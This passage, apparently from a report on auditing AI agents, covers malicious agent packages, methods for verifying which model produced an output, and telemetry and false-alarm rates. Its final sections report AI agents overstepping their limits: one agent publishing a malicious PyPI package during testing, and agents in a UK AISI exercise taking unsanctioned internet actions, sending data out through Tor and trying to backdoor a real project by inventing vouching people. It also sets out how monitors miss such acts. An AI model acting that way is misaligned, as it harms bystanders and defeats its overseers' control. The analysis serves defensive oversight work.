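The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark's owner maintains a genuine project of that name on GitHub. Somebody else copied its code and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Koi Security found that fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

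Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in behaviour. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 downloads in total before its removal. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people were affected, because one automated build can account for dozens and the total seems to include the harmless versions. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have been exposed, but the real number is unknown. Removing the package from npm did not protect people who had already installed it.

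An investigator could have detected the change in version 1.0.16 from a digest of the package, but probably not from a digest of the tool definition, because the added line didn't need to change the tool's name, description or parameters. A company that required provenance from Postmark's own repository would have rejected every version, including the fifteen harmless ones, because the impostor couldn't produce that provenance.

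LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to many language models, so it is often part of a harness. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions stole passwords, keys and other credentials. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner.

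According to the security firm Integrity360, an autonomous AI bot had stolen a privileged token from the Trivy project in late February, and a criminal group later used the remaining access to distribute a malicious copy of the scanner. LiteLLM's build didn't pin its Trivy version, so it ran the malicious copy.

The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro recounts that a bug made it start endless copies of itself until the computer crashed, and an engineer at FutureSearch investigated the crash. LiteLLM was downloaded about 3.4 million times a day, but nobody has published a reliable count of victims. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a secondary account to treat with caution, reports that the malicious versions were downloaded 46,996 times and that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted one.

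Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image pins its dependencies. LiteLLM then published the digests of releases it had checked. A company that recorded package digests in its traces could compare them with the published ones to find the affected runs, and from those, the credentials to replace. A company that had recorded only the name "litellm" would have had to treat every machine that installed it that morning as compromised.

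### When the malicious package has a valid signature

A signature doesn't make a component safe. The signer may be malicious or careless, or an attacker may have taken over the signer's systems. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026 is a documented example of the problem in software packages.

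SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker proposed a code change to TanStack, and a misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the main project's privileges.
2. That code planted files in a cache that the project's release build later reused.
3. During the release build, the planted code read the build's identity token from memory and used it to publish malicious packages.

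The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. These versions had genuine attestations that listed the right repository, workflow and build platform, so a check for the expected builder would have passed. The malware spread to other projects, and the security vendor Snyk counts 373 malicious versions of 169 packages in that wave. In an earlier wave in April, the malware wrote itself into a settings file of the coding agent Claude Code. Removing the infected package might not remove that entry, which is a good reason to record a digest of the agent's settings too.

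Sources disagree about what the attack shows about SLSA. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack with automated package analysis, wrote that the packages had valid Build L3 attestations. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, and that an L3 platform would have blocked the attack because one build could not have planted files in another's cache. The project is defending its own standard, but its published L3 requirements do include this isolation. To reach L3 on GitHub, developers have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they all depend on whoever controls that workflow.

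Provenance was still useful in this case. The attestations pointed to a specific workflow, and both runs that published the malicious packages had failed because the project's own tests caught a problem. SLSA argues that an alert on packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that outsiders noticed it in about 20 minutes anyway.

The three attacks roughly show which compromises provenance can reveal. It would have exposed the fake Postmark tool. It could also have exposed the LiteLLM releases, which bypassed the project's normal release process, as long as the genuine releases had provenance and users required it. Checking attestations would not have caught the TanStack attack, because the attacker took over the real release build. That takes considerably more work than copying a project or using a leaked token.

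An independent rebuild can catch some of the attacks that get through. Another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published file. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would have differed from the malicious one. The comparison works only if the build gives identical output each time, and it can't detect malicious code in the source itself.

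Rebuilding a large model is rarely practical, because training it again costs too much and usually produces slightly different weights. A producer may therefore unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. If the attestation lists the training datasets by digest, an auditor who later learns that one of them was poisoned can find every signed model that used it. If the company's traces include each model's root digest, the auditor can also find every payment those models handled.

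## Can an outsider check that the approved model produced an output?

The invoice company, like most customers, uses its model over the internet, so it has no model files to hash. It sends the context and gets back a tool call and a model name, and it has to trust the provider that the named model produced the call.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the provider could save money, including using a smaller model, rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), shortening the context or reusing an old answer to a similar request. Honest mistakes can also make the output differ from what the approved model would produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that host Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights, in which some hosts' tool calls reached only 61 to 72% similarity to those of a reference version.

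A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it disclosed that it would silently degrade the model's answers if a classifier detected work on frontier language models. The methods included changing the prompt and adding steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal values. Anthropic reversed this decision after protests, and Fable now switches visibly to another model for such requests. A useful check therefore has to cover hidden prompts and settings as well as weights.

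### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a machine that the processor isolates from everything else on it, including the administrator, and whose memory it encrypts. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report of which software is in that environment. For a hosted model, the process goes roughly like this:

1. At start-up, the hardware computes a digest of the first software it loads into the environment. That software hashes the next program before starting it, and so on. This is measured start-up.
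2. One of the measured programs hashes the weights and refuses to load them if they don't match an approved digest. Without this step, the report would cover the server program but not the model.
3. The customer sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, the digests, the firmware version and a public key that the environment has just created.
4. The customer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the firmware is current, that the random number is the right one and that the digests match published values.
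5. The customer encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the measured software can read it.

The random number prevents the provider from sending an old report, and the public key ties the report to this conversation. Without the key, a provider could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a set-up in which the published values in step 4 are fingerprints of public source code, and auditors compare the report with them. Public logs keep the reports, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. The invoice company could store a report with events 3 and 5 for the same reason. If the provider keeps its server code secret, the customer learns only that the server is running the same unknown program as yesterday.

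Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which lie outside the main processor's protected memory. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes attestation that combines Intel's TDX environments with NVIDIA's H100 GPU, so the customer depends on both chip makers. The H100 measures its own firmware and configuration, including whether it is in confidential computing mode. The GPU is untrusted by default, and the TDX environment protects the GPU's memory only when the host machine assigns the GPU to that environment.

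The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists what a user of AMD's attestation has to take on trust: AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, distributes authentic certificates and ships firmware without exploitable flaws. The primer also points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

Researchers have broken some of these assumptions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that both place a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the fact that current processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key stays the same. In TEE.fail, the attacker observes the encrypted traffic and infers secrets from it. In Battering RAM, the attacker extracts secrets by making several addresses lead to one physical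 location. Fixing the cause requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

If the secret is the key that signs reports, whoever has it can sign a report for software that never ran. *TEE Anchor* notes that an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself, so the attack is harder in a well-guarded data centre. This should reassure a model developer that rents machines from a cloud company, but it is much less reassuring to a customer who suspects the provider, if the provider owns the data centre and employs the guards.

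Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors that extracts the root seed of the signing key. AMD introduced keys that depend on the firmware version so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware couldn't pass as an updated one. An attacker with the seed can make such a machine pass anyway. Customers can refuse reports from that generation of chips, but only if they know about the problem.

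Attestation can keep the weights secret from both the customer and the cloud company. The developer stores them encrypted and releases the key only to an environment with the right attestation report. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools to protect both model weights and users' data. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference.

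### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights, the context and the settings could simply repeat the model call and compare the outputs. This often fails even if the provider is honest, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

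The computer can't store 0.1 or 0.2 exactly in binary. Their sum rounds to slightly more than 0.3, and the excess remains after adding 0.3. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives a sum that rounds to exactly 0.5, so the excess never appears. Language models mostly use 16 bits or fewer per number, so their rounding errors are much larger.

A model computes each internal value by adding up thousands of products. To save time, the GPU splits the sum into parts, and the split depends on the shape of the data. Servers batch requests from many customers, so the shape depends on how busy the service is. *CoRun* (2026) identifies this batching as a major reason why the same prompt, settings and random seed can give different outputs. The invoice agent's answer could therefore, in principle, depend on how many other customers were using the service at 09:14.

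Usually the differences have no effect, because one candidate for the next token is much more likely than the others. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

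Providers can avoid this with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one returns the same result for a token whatever else is in the batch. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache must also be deterministic, because they determine which tokens, positions and stored results the kernels receive.

Estimates of the cost differ widely:

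- In *CoRun*, batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard version.
- In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when a single request needed determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency for a complete system.

The first figure is the worst case for one operation, and the second comes from a server with mixed traffic. EigenAI's developers measured their own system, with kernels they had tuned for one generation of NVIDIA chips and a fixed set of software. A provider that standardises its hardware and does similar engineering work may get close to their figure. *CoRun* instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that most ordinary kernels give repeatable results.

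If inference is deterministic, an auditor can rerun the model, and a match is strong evidence that the approved model produced that exact output, down to each digit of the account number. But the auditor needs the same type of chip, the same software, the random seed and the complete context, including any system message that the provider adds. The auditor also needs the weights, so the provider of a closed model has to pick someone it trusts with them. Alternatively, several parties can run the model and a referee can resolve disagreements. Song notes that this requires at least one honest party, and each party needs a copy of the model.

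### Statistical comparison with a trusted copy

If an auditor can't expect an exact match, they can test whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. Karvonen and colleagues do this with Token-DiFR, which relies on how models choose tokens. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Two parties with the same random seed get the same noise.

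1. The provider generates a reply with an agreed seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. This is cheaper than generating the reply, because the copy can process all the tokens in parallel.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise and finds the token it would have chosen.
4. The verifier measures how far the provider's token falls short of that choice.
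5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold from runs known to be honest.

If $v$ is the verifier's token and $p$ the provider's, the gap is

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_p + T g_p)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. Suppose that at one position in the invoice run the verifier's total is 8.41 for "pay" and 8.40 for "flag". If the provider returned "flag", the gap is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. If the provider returned a token with a total of 3.20, the gap is 5.21, which suggests that it ran something else.

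Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each configuration. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens in the two smaller models. Detecting an 8-bit cache, a subtler change, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model and a mixture of GPU types, the method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, but it could when the verifier had the same hardware and software as the provider.

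The threshold depends on which runs count as honest. For the largest model, a different but legitimate software library produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. The researchers left that library out of their main honest group, and they acknowledge that users have to decide which differences to accept.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, a company that tests 1,000 batches of tokens a day would get about ten false alarms a day from an honest provider. It should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to test more, not as proof of cheating.

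The shared seed makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can still use the trusted copy to measure how unlikely each token in the reply is, but a provider running a quantized model can adjust the temperature until the average looks normal. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, this reduced the simpler detector to nearly chance level, while Token-DiFR still worked.

The main limitation for an investigator is that the method needs many tokens, and the tool call that paid the invoice may be only 50 tokens long. If the provider had used a cheaper model for that call and the approved model for the next thousand calls, the average would barely change. Token-DiFR can show that a service generally runs the approved model, but not whether it did so at event 5.

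The model's internal values contain much more information per token. In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider compresses thousands of these values into a short fingerprint for each token, and the verifier compares it with a fingerprint from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. However, the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could write a payment order by hand, run the right model over it and submit a valid fingerprint.

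Customers without the model's weights can compare a suspect service with one they trust, such as the developer's own. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an audit that uses at most a few hundred output tokens. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one call to the suspect service per prompt, but it also needs a reference model. Audit prompts have to resemble ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognises them can send them to the genuine model.

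Agents pose another problem for text-based tests. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that when a model calls a tool, many services discard the text and return only the structured action. Providers also add their own system prompts, which can change the text so much that a test flags an honest provider as dishonest. *AgentProv* therefore tests how the model uses tools.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer check a single output without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. With each reply, it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced the reply from the customer's prompt. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

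Checking such a proof takes far less work than running the model, because the checker tests the computation at random points. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a model's work, is a good example. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last number should be 50. The checker picks a random vector, say (2, 5), and multiplies it by the second matrix to get (40, 54), then by the first to get (148, 336). The claimed product times (2, 5) is (148, 341), so the claim is false. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

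In a real proof, the checker can't see the matrices. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum, step by step, to a claim about one random point in the committed data. Operations that aren't made up of addition and multiplication, such as rounding, are handled with table lookups.

The equations in a proof must hold exactly, so most systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integers, at some loss of accuracy. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that the integer version of Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The mismatches probably do little harm, because the alternative tokens are often equally good. Integer versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

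The mismatch matters if the provider serves the original model but proves the integer version. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype with this problem. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would have failed a strict check on all 192. The provider can either serve the integer model itself or accept a looser check, but a looser check gives the customer weaker assurance.

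Proofs have become much faster. The times below are per token of prompt and reply, calculated from the published totals or speeds.

| System | Model | Tokens in the test | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, about 0.1 billion parameters | 16 | 6.5 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | 51 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 0.023 seconds |
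| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | 0.009 seconds |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and is for an ordinary processor, while Sable and FlashProve each use one GPU. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for VerInf. It also mentions the company Attestable, which claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but hasn't published its code. Llama 4 Maverick is easier to prove than its size suggests because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

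Proving an output still takes far more computation than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but the baseline is Sable's own integer server, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds without a GPU.

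The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one generated token. An optional setting checks the whole reply by a looser standard, apparently with no measurable loss of speed. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. Unlike FlashProve, though, Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 Sable proofs, so the system is meant for open models.

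FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time needed to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match.

For agents, the first limit is context length. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens and Sable's tests go up to 16,384, but the earlier storage example assumed an average context of 100,000. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, proving one such context would take 15 minutes of GPU time, and probably much longer, because the computation needed for attention grows faster than the context length. If each of the 200 steps in the storage example needed a 19 MB proof, the proofs would total 3.8 GB,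 compared with 0.6 MB for the text.

Spot checks are one way to reduce the computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only a sampled path through it. In the paper's comparison, zkLLM, an older full proof system, took 388.3 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the revealed path includes some of the model's weights.

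Song proposes spot checks that keep the weights hidden and work with ordinary floating-point serving. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, the chance that $k$ random samples all miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this is $2^{-105}$. A provider that tries $2^{64}$ times to get a lucky sample still has at most a $2^{-41}$ chance of success. But on these default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. The check is enough to deter a provider from running a cheaper model throughout, but it wouldn't protect the account number in a payment order, which is a handful of tokens in a long reply. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 would require about 6.6 times the resources for the proof and still leave room for a changed account number. Song, an independent researcher working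 alone, has tested the full response proof only on small models.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What the customer must trust | What it shows | Cost | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The chip makers, their firmware and keys, and anyone with physical access | Which software and weights were on the machine | Particular hardware, and server code that outsiders can check | Yes |
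| Running the model again | Whoever reruns it | The recorded input leads to this exact output | A second run, plus 1.8% to more than 50% slower serving in published tests | Not from whoever reruns it |
| Statistical comparison | The trusted copy and the choice of threshold | The service generally behaves like the approved model | One cheaper pass over a sample of replies | Not from the verifier, except in tests that use only outputs |
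| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking program | An integer version of the committed model fits this output | 41 to 94 times the ordinary computation | Yes with FlashProve, no with Sable |

Attestation is currently the most practical choice for a closed model running an agent with long contexts, because the customer doesn't need the weights and the overhead doesn't rise steeply with context length. It protects least against a provider that has its own data centre and the skill to open a server. Comparing a sample of outputs with those from a trusted service would add some independent evidence. For an open model, an auditor can rerun suspicious calls.

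All four also require someone to have approved a specific version. According to the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods and would let auditors tell whether outside evaluations still apply to it. For this to work, the evaluators have to publish the digest or commitment of the model they tested, not just its name.

### Authentic outputs and false inputs

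In the invoice run, all of these checks could pass even though the approved model made a bad decision, because it did return both tool calls.

The methods also don't check whether the information in the context is true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what *FlashProve-Next* protects. If a tampered accounting tool had returned a message saying that the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone, the model's next output would still have been authentic. A proof would tie that output to the false message, which would help an investigator, but someone would still have to call the supplier to find out that nobody had confirmed the account.

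## What can telemetry catch while the agent is still running?

A phone call to the supplier could have saved the 4,800 euros, but only if somebody had known to make it before event 7. Only one model call and one policy check came between the change of bank details and the payment, which probably took a few seconds. Live monitoring helps in such a case only if the warning reaches someone who can stop the agent in that time and who isn't already busy with false alarms.

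### From event to response

An event passes through roughly six stages on the way.

| Stage | What it needs | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Events with a time and a trace identifier | The change of bank details reaches the monitoring system |
| Normalisation | Common field names, and one identity for the agent across systems | "Vendor" in one log and "payee" in another become the same field |
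| Fixed rules | Tool names, arguments and the tools the task allows | A payment goes to an account that changed within the past day |
| Comparison with usual behaviour | Weeks of history for this agent | The agent has seldom changed bank details before |
| Review by a model or a person | The user's request, the context and the recent tool calls | The reviewer reads the paragraph about the new bank |
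| Containment | Control over credentials, queued actions and the machine | The company blocks the payment |

Collection can be the slowest automatic stage. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that Uber has run for over ten months to watch coding agents on employees' laptops. The system covers more than 7,200 machines and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, a sensor reads the files in which tools such as Cursor and Claude Code store their sessions. Each reading takes 0.18 seconds, but an event waits about half an hour on average before the sensor collects it.

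Streaming is much faster. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that signaled violations a median of 8.4 milliseconds after the end of a span, with enforcement 127 milliseconds after the end of the span. But a span ends when its operation ends. If the operation is a bank transfer, the bank has already responded by then, and enforcement can stop only what the agent does next. A check can stop the transfer itself only if it runs before the tool call, as it does in Aegis.

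The later stages depend on normalisation because a fixed rule, like an investigator's search, can miss attributes that OpenTelemetry has renamed. SC Media, a security trade publication, recommends sending agent events to a company's existing security tools, because those tools hold the identity records and analysts already use them. It warns that a separate system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches".

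The same guide suggests an alert when an agent uses credentials from an unexpected environment, calls a tool not listed for its task or makes more downstream calls than its delegation allows. These rules depend on a register of what each agent may do. SC Media says most organisations don't have one and suggests starting with a handwritten inventory of the agents in high-consequence work. None of the three rules would have flagged the invoice run, because the agent used its own credentials and its usual tools. The rule in the table would have flagged it, but only if someone had thought of that rule beforehand.

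SC Media proposes an alert when an agent's output volume exceeds its historical average by more than three standard deviations. If the volume follows a bell curve, about 0.13% of ordinary values are above that limit, which would mean about 1,300 false alerts a day for a million daily events.

Uber's system reviews sessions with two language models. A fast model screens every session and clears the obviously harmless ones. A slower model investigates the rest, and it can look up a tool's source code, known attack patterns and company policy. Analysts then read whatever is left. In tests, review took an average of 2.3 seconds for sessions that the fast model cleared and 29.7 seconds for those that went on to the slower model.

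### Harms that finish before anyone reads the alert

SC Media notes that an agent can make hundreds of API calls within seconds. It could delete a folder or empty a database table before even the fast model returned a result.

Leaked credentials are another example. Li and colleagues found hundreds of them, but the credential had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Replacing a leaked password limits the damage but doesn't recover the copy. Uber therefore added a check that searches each prompt for passwords and keys before the agent receives it, and blocks the prompt if necessary. Of the 212 different credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. There is no figure for the ones it missed. A simple pattern search works well here because passwords and keys tend to have a recognisable form, unlike a sentence about a supplier's new bank.

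Hourly checks can also be too slow. During an evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for cyber security work, published a malicious package on PyPI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the package was live for roughly an hour and ran on fifteen real systems. A sensor that ran hourly might not have reported the upload until the package was gone.

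Alerts are more useful against harms that take hours or days, such as a payment queued for the next morning or a long attempt to win a stranger's trust.

### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Speed is of little use if nobody can pick out the real alerts. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector finds 99% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of alerts that are real is

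$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} \approx \frac{9.9}{1{,}010} \approx 1\%$$

The detector is good by any ordinary standard, but it produces a thousand false alarms a day because it checks almost a million harmless calls. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. Raising the detection rate to 100% would change almost nothing, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% would leave ten false alarms a day, and half of all alerts would be real.

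If the company can't build such a detector, it can change what reaches the reviewer. Suppose the million calls come from 5,000 tasks of 200 calls each, and five of those tasks contain two harmful calls each, as the invoice run did. Suppose also that false alarms occur at random, and that 20,000 of the calls, including all ten harmful ones, move money, change important records or send something outside the company.

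| What reaches the reviewer | Alerts a day | Real ones | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged call | 1,010 | 9.9 calls | 1% |
| Every task with at least one flag | 911 | 5 tasks | 0.5% |
| Every task with at least two flags | 92 | 4.9 tasks | 5% |
| Flagged calls among the 20,000 high-impact ones | 30 | 9.9 calls | 33% |

Grouping flags by task barely reduces the number of alerts on its own, because the thousand false alarms are spread over about 900 tasks. Most of the reduction comes from requiring a second flag in the same task. Requiring a third would leave only about six false alarms, but it would find only about one of the five harmful tasks, since each has just two harmful calls to flag.

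Real false alarms tend to cluster. At Uber, most came from sessions with a lot of context, such as those analyzing a large codebase, and one such session might set off a dozen flags. As a result, grouping saves the reviewer more work than in the table, but the two-flag requirement filters out fewer false alarms.

Checking only high-impact calls gives the best result here, and it works even if an attack needs only one call. But it leaves all other calls unchecked, so an agent that read a file of passwords would go unnoticed until it tried to send them somewhere.

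### What the operational studies measured

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) supports combining signals, though only in a simulation of a large cloud provider. Rules that matched known attack signatures found 73% of the attacks, with 4,640 false alarms a day. Limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. A method that merged related signals and gave more weight to rare ones found 49% with at most ten false alarms a day. Another, which linked the alerts of tuned rules in a graph, found 65% with at most one a day. The researchers wrote the simulation themselves from public descriptions of Google's systems, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the percentages.

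In the Uber deployment, which ran on real traffic, analysts judged 34% of the alerts they received to be genuine and 49% false. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The 34% is far better than 1%, partly because the two models had already removed most of the harmless sessions and partly because leaked credentials are fairly common.

On the researchers' own benchmark, the system raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks and found 28 of 42 attacks. Three competing detectors raised between 30 and 40 false alarms each. But zero in 260 is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. Attacks also make up 14% of the benchmark's tasks, far more than any company would expect to see. The system did worst on permission abuse, finding one attack in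 five. An accounts agent that misuses its right to edit bank details would arguably belong in that category.

Microsoft's results look better still, but they are for detecting computer attacks in general, not misbehaving agents. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts, only some of the total, and judged 80.1% of them correct. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an intrusion, when there is little evidence and an attack can look like an unusual but innocent login. The detector works on incidents already under investigation and raised an alert in 15% of them, so the base rate is probably much higher than in a stream of raw tool calls.

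OpenAI uses a language model to review what its internal coding agents have done. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months this monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from OpenAI's own tests, and none at the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, which a small team can read. The monitor also caught everything employees had reported separately, but this is a modest test because people report only what they notice. It reviews actions after they happen, so for now it can limit damage but can't prevent the first harmful step.

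These precision figures don't show how many real incidents went undetected. Only the simulation and the benchmark can measure missed attacks, because their designers planted the attacks.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the abilities of new models for the British government, had seven models attempt a cyber security exercise on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine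 of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, the agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise, tried to get malicious code into it, and invented people to vouch for the code. The run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from the institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes. Someone outside both the project and the test warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer refused it.

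On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring alerted staff to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed code change. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the affected machines. They found all 19 actions only over the following hours and days, by scanning and reading the transcripts of all 122 runs.

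That hour is a good response time, but it is measured from the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute acknowledges that its monitoring caught the behaviour "after the fact" and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, contrasts this with an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June, which the agency responsible learned of only on 10 September, 84 days later.

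The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust. With 19 unsanctioned actions, that is about one per 11,000 messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages would have raised about 210 false alarms alongside the 19 real ones. The comparison is loose because one action could span many messages.

AISI now plans to have a second model review each action before the agent carries it out. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that AISI has doubts about how well this will work in cyber tests, where permitted actions also look like attacks. A list of permitted internet addresses avoids much of this difficulty, because checking an address doesn't require judging intent. Adding such a list had been in AISI's backlog since April, but AISI gave priority to building harder exercises.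 It now requires a justification for open internet access.

### Containment that keeps the evidence

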